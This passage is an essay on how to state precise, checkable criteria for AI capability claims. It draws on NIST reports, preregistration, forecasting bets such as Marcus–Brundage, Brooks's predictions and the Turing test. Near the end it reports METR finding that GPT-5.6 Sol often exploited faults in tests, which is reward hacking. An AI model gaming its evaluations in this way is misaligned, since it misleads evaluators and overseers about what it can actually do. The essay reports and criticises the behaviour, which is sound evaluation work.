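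In February, NIST followed the draft with a report on calculating uncertainty. The report used results from 22 language models on three benchmarks to illustrate a statistical method that often gives more precise margins of error than current practice. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes an August draft that sets out a four-stage method for organisations that want to build their own tests, as the shop would have to do. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, the agency has also begun testing models on data they have not seen, which makes it much harder for them to pass from memory.

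None of these documents specifies how good is good enough. A July 2026 guide from a network of government AI institutes, NAAIMES (2026), explicitly excludes the interpretation of results and most agent-specific issues, referring readers to other work for the latter. The shop has to choose the 98% threshold itself by working out how much a wrong refund costs.

### Registering the plan first

An author can meet most of these standards after seeing the results. Preregistration prevents this by having the author deposit a dated plan before the test, somewhere they can't edit it without anyone noticing. The plan fixes the sample, the criterion, the threshold, the stopping rule and the calculations. Social scientists already do this, and McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state whether they preregistered their tests.

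Suppose the refund company's agent is right exactly 98% of the time on each of 20 kinds of product, and the company tests 1,000 decisions on each. The agent has just under a 4% chance of passing the test for any one kind, but a better than even chance of passing at least one of the 20 tests. Without a registered plan, the company could announce that its agent had passed the test for garden furniture, and nobody outside the company would know about the other 19 tests.

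If the testers discover halfway through that the shop's records are missing a week, they should change the plan, publish the change with its date, and, if they can, report the result under both the old plan and the new one. Registration only shows which criterion came first, and doesn't improve a bad one.

### How forecasters settle what counts

People who bet on AI write resolution criteria that others can check, because the loser has a reason to dispute the result. Manifold's *What will be the best normalized score achieved* is a prediction market on the best AI score by the end of 2025 on RE-Bench, a set of seven AI research tasks. Its criteria name the organisation whose figure decides the answer, put a score that falls exactly on a boundary in the higher bracket, and exclude systems that have an unfair advantage over the people who set the human scores.

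A criterion can include a number and still be imprecise. Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* quotes an older bet in which one condition was that Tesla's self-driving software make fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles. The two sides could easily disagree about which mistakes are major. Even if they agreed, the car would have to drive about 300,000 miles without a major mistake to establish the rate. Another condition is more precise. It requires a robot to wash the dishes, take them out and stack them in a cabinet without breaking any, in less than 120% of the average human time.

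A criterion can seem clear until someone tries to apply it. In *hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster revisited ten predictions about what AI would be able to do by the end of the year. Each of five fields had one task that the forecaster gave an 80% chance and a harder one given a 20% chance. A prediction about a mathematics journal had seemed clearly fulfilled, but turned out to be ambiguous on a closer reading. The mathematician Daniel Litt had less trouble with a bet on a similar subject. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* reports that he conceded that AI could write a paper worthy of a prestigious journal.

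### The Marcus–Brundage bet

The best-known bet of this kind dates from 30 December 2024. In Marcus and Brundage's *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Gary Marcus, the critic who objects to METR's 50% standard, bets against Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of these ten tasks by the end of 2027:

1. Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and answer questions about it.
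2. Do the same for a new novel.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts.
4. Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Reliably write bug-free programs of over 10,000 lines from a plain description.
7. Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize.
8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar.
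9. Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize.
10. Turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

Tasks 7 to 9 allow little or no human involvement. Brundage staked $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000, so the bet makes sense for him only if he thinks his chance of winning is at least 91%. At one point, forecasters in Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance.

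The bet handles some difficulties well. It limits each task to roughly a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. It rules out building a separate system for each of the ten tasks, though it permits some tailoring. The judges may also count a task that is technically feasible but that nobody has bothered to attempt, perhaps because it wouldn't be profitable.

Other wording in the bet is loose. "Reliably" is not tied to a success rate, and no amount of testing can show that a long program is free of bugs. Marcus and Brundage handle this by giving broad discretion to a panel they both agree on. Unlike a fixed formula, the panel can reject a result that meets the letter of a task in a silly way. But outsiders can't predict its verdicts, especially on literary quality. Those verdicts could decide the bet, because an AI that fails tasks 7, 8 and 9 can complete at most seven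 of the ten, too few for Brundage to win.

The bet is still open, with almost 13 months to go. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026), who is a party to the bet, put the number of tasks solved by September at "approximately zero". His count looks too low, because AI has already turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean, which is task 10 on an enormous scale. After Litt criticised that task, the two sides narrowed it to converting all of 20 papers from different fields that rely on mathematics already in the formal libraries, or close to it. Converting all 20 would satisfy the bet, although it would establish only that the AI's success rate is at least about 86%.

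Task 9 shows why a claim should state in advance how much human help is allowed. Two days after the Riemann proof was announced, Marcus (2026) stressed in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* that a gifted mathematician had guided the AI for months. Alpöge gives Claude more credit in his own letter, reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. He says he chose the two ideas to combine and found the right setting for them, and Claude then supplied steps that amazed him. On either account, human involvement was far more than "little", so the proof wouldn't satisfy task 9. OpenAI's October results stand a better chance because most came from single prompts, though the dispute would then be over whether any of them is comparable to a Nobel discovery.

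### Brooks and the hidden helpers

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, which he has promised to review every year until 2050. "NET 2032" means no earlier than 2032, "BY 2032" means by that year, and "NIML" means not in his lifetime, which he takes to mean not before 2050. He never edits the original text. As the dates pass, he colours each prediction to show whether it was accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic. He says the predictions have held up well but were slightly too optimistic overall.

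In his 2025 review he added a category called "hemming and hawing" for cases where something he had expected much later seems to have happened, but people are secretly helping. The public thinks the company has delivered the technology it promised, while he thinks it has delivered something else.

The category is useful because a refund agent that secretly passed every difficult request to a team abroad would look just like one that decided those requests itself. But its costs would be different, and it would stop handling difficult requests if the team were unavailable.

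But Brooks wrote the predictions, chose the new category and decides what goes in it, so he can read his criteria in his own favour. His prediction about driverless taxis, dated no earlier than 2032, is a good test. By his own account, a self-driving car originally meant one with no driver on board and no remote driver giving control inputs. Waymo's staff advise the cars without driving them, which arguably satisfies that definition and would make Brooks too pessimistic by eight years. Waymo's remote help isn't entirely secret either, since outsiders can count the stops in California's filings.

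A limit on remote help would have settled whether his prediction was right, even if, as he could reply, nobody in 2018 imagined a driverless service with a control room behind it. Waymo's rate is one stop every 200 miles, so a limit of one request per 1,000 miles would have proved him right so far, and a limit of one per 100 miles would have proved him wrong. He now says that the rate of human intervention will decide whether self-driving cars succeed, but he still gives no figure. His new predictions are harder to mark in other ways too. For example, he predicts that the dexterity of humanoid robots will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036.

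### When meeting the criterion settles little

A system can meet a precise criterion without settling the question people cared about. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing found the question "Can machines think?" too vague. Notes from the Circus' *The Automated Understudy* recounts how he replaced it with a game in which a person exchanges written messages with a machine and tries to tell whether it is human. He predicted that in about fifty years an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly identifying the machine after five minutes.

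In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, ran a version of the Turing test in which each questioner chatted with a person and an AI at the same time for five minutes, then chose which was human. When they told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a shy young person who knew internet slang, questioners judged it to be the human 73% of the time. Without that instruction, the figure was 36%.

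This result easily met Turing's standard, but it persuaded few people that GPT-4.5 thinks. It supports a good constrained claim about one model, given one instruction, in short text chats with students and people recruited online. Concluding that the model thinks requires a further argument that nothing could pass so well without thought. The large effect of a single instruction about personality counts against that argument, because the instruction changed how human the model seemed but presumably not how well it could reason.

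A system can also meet a criterion by cheating. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model exploited faults in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated in its standard setup (METR 2026). Its 50% time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures reliable. Its standard rule is to count cheating as failure, so it did not choose the rule after seeing the results. Anyone making a claim about an agent should state how they count cheating, who looks for it, and how.

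### Moved goalposts and honest corrections

When a system meets a criterion, critics often say the test was poor. Sometimes they are right, and keeping a bad test just to be fair would help nobody. But if critics find a new fault in every test that AI passes, no result can prove them wrong.

Someone who changes a test is correcting it honestly, rather than moving the goalposts to protect their opinion, if they name a fault that would distort any system's result, apply the change to past failures as well as past successes, and leave the original verdict on record. They should also publish the new criterion before the next result comes in.

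OpenAI's criticism of programming benchmarks has been even-handed. It abandoned SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 after finding serious faults in 59.4% of the problems it audited, and evidence that models had seen the answers. Faulty problems can reject good code, and leaked answers can let bad code through, so scores could be too low or too high. OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, on which the best scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July, Notes from the Circus reports, it withdrew that recommendation because about 30% of the new tasks were broken too. The withdrawal was embarrassing for OpenAI, which is some evidence that it acted in good faith.

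The change to the maths task in the Marcus–Brundage bet also passes, since both sides published it years before the deadline. Marcus's point about human help with the Riemann proof passes too, for the purposes of the bet, because the condition was already in the text in 2024. Brooks's extra category does less well because it can only soften verdicts that he was too pessimistic, although he has kept his original words on record, which most forecasters don't do. A symmetrical scheme would also have a category for things that look unfinished but already work.

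Optimists also change their deadlines and definitions. Marcus points out that in April 2024 Musk expected AI smarter than any single human by about the end of 2025. In August 2026 Musk predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027, without mentioning the earlier date. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, used an easier definition instead. According to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026), he said that artificial general intelligence had already arrived, meaning an agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at 0%.

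Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, says in a comment reprinted by Mowshowitz that proving the Riemann hypothesis was *the* mathematical result people had named in advance as a sign of dangerously advanced AI. AI has now helped to prove it, and anyone who named it should record that, even if they have since decided it was a bad sign to choose. They can then name a better sign and say how much human help it allows.
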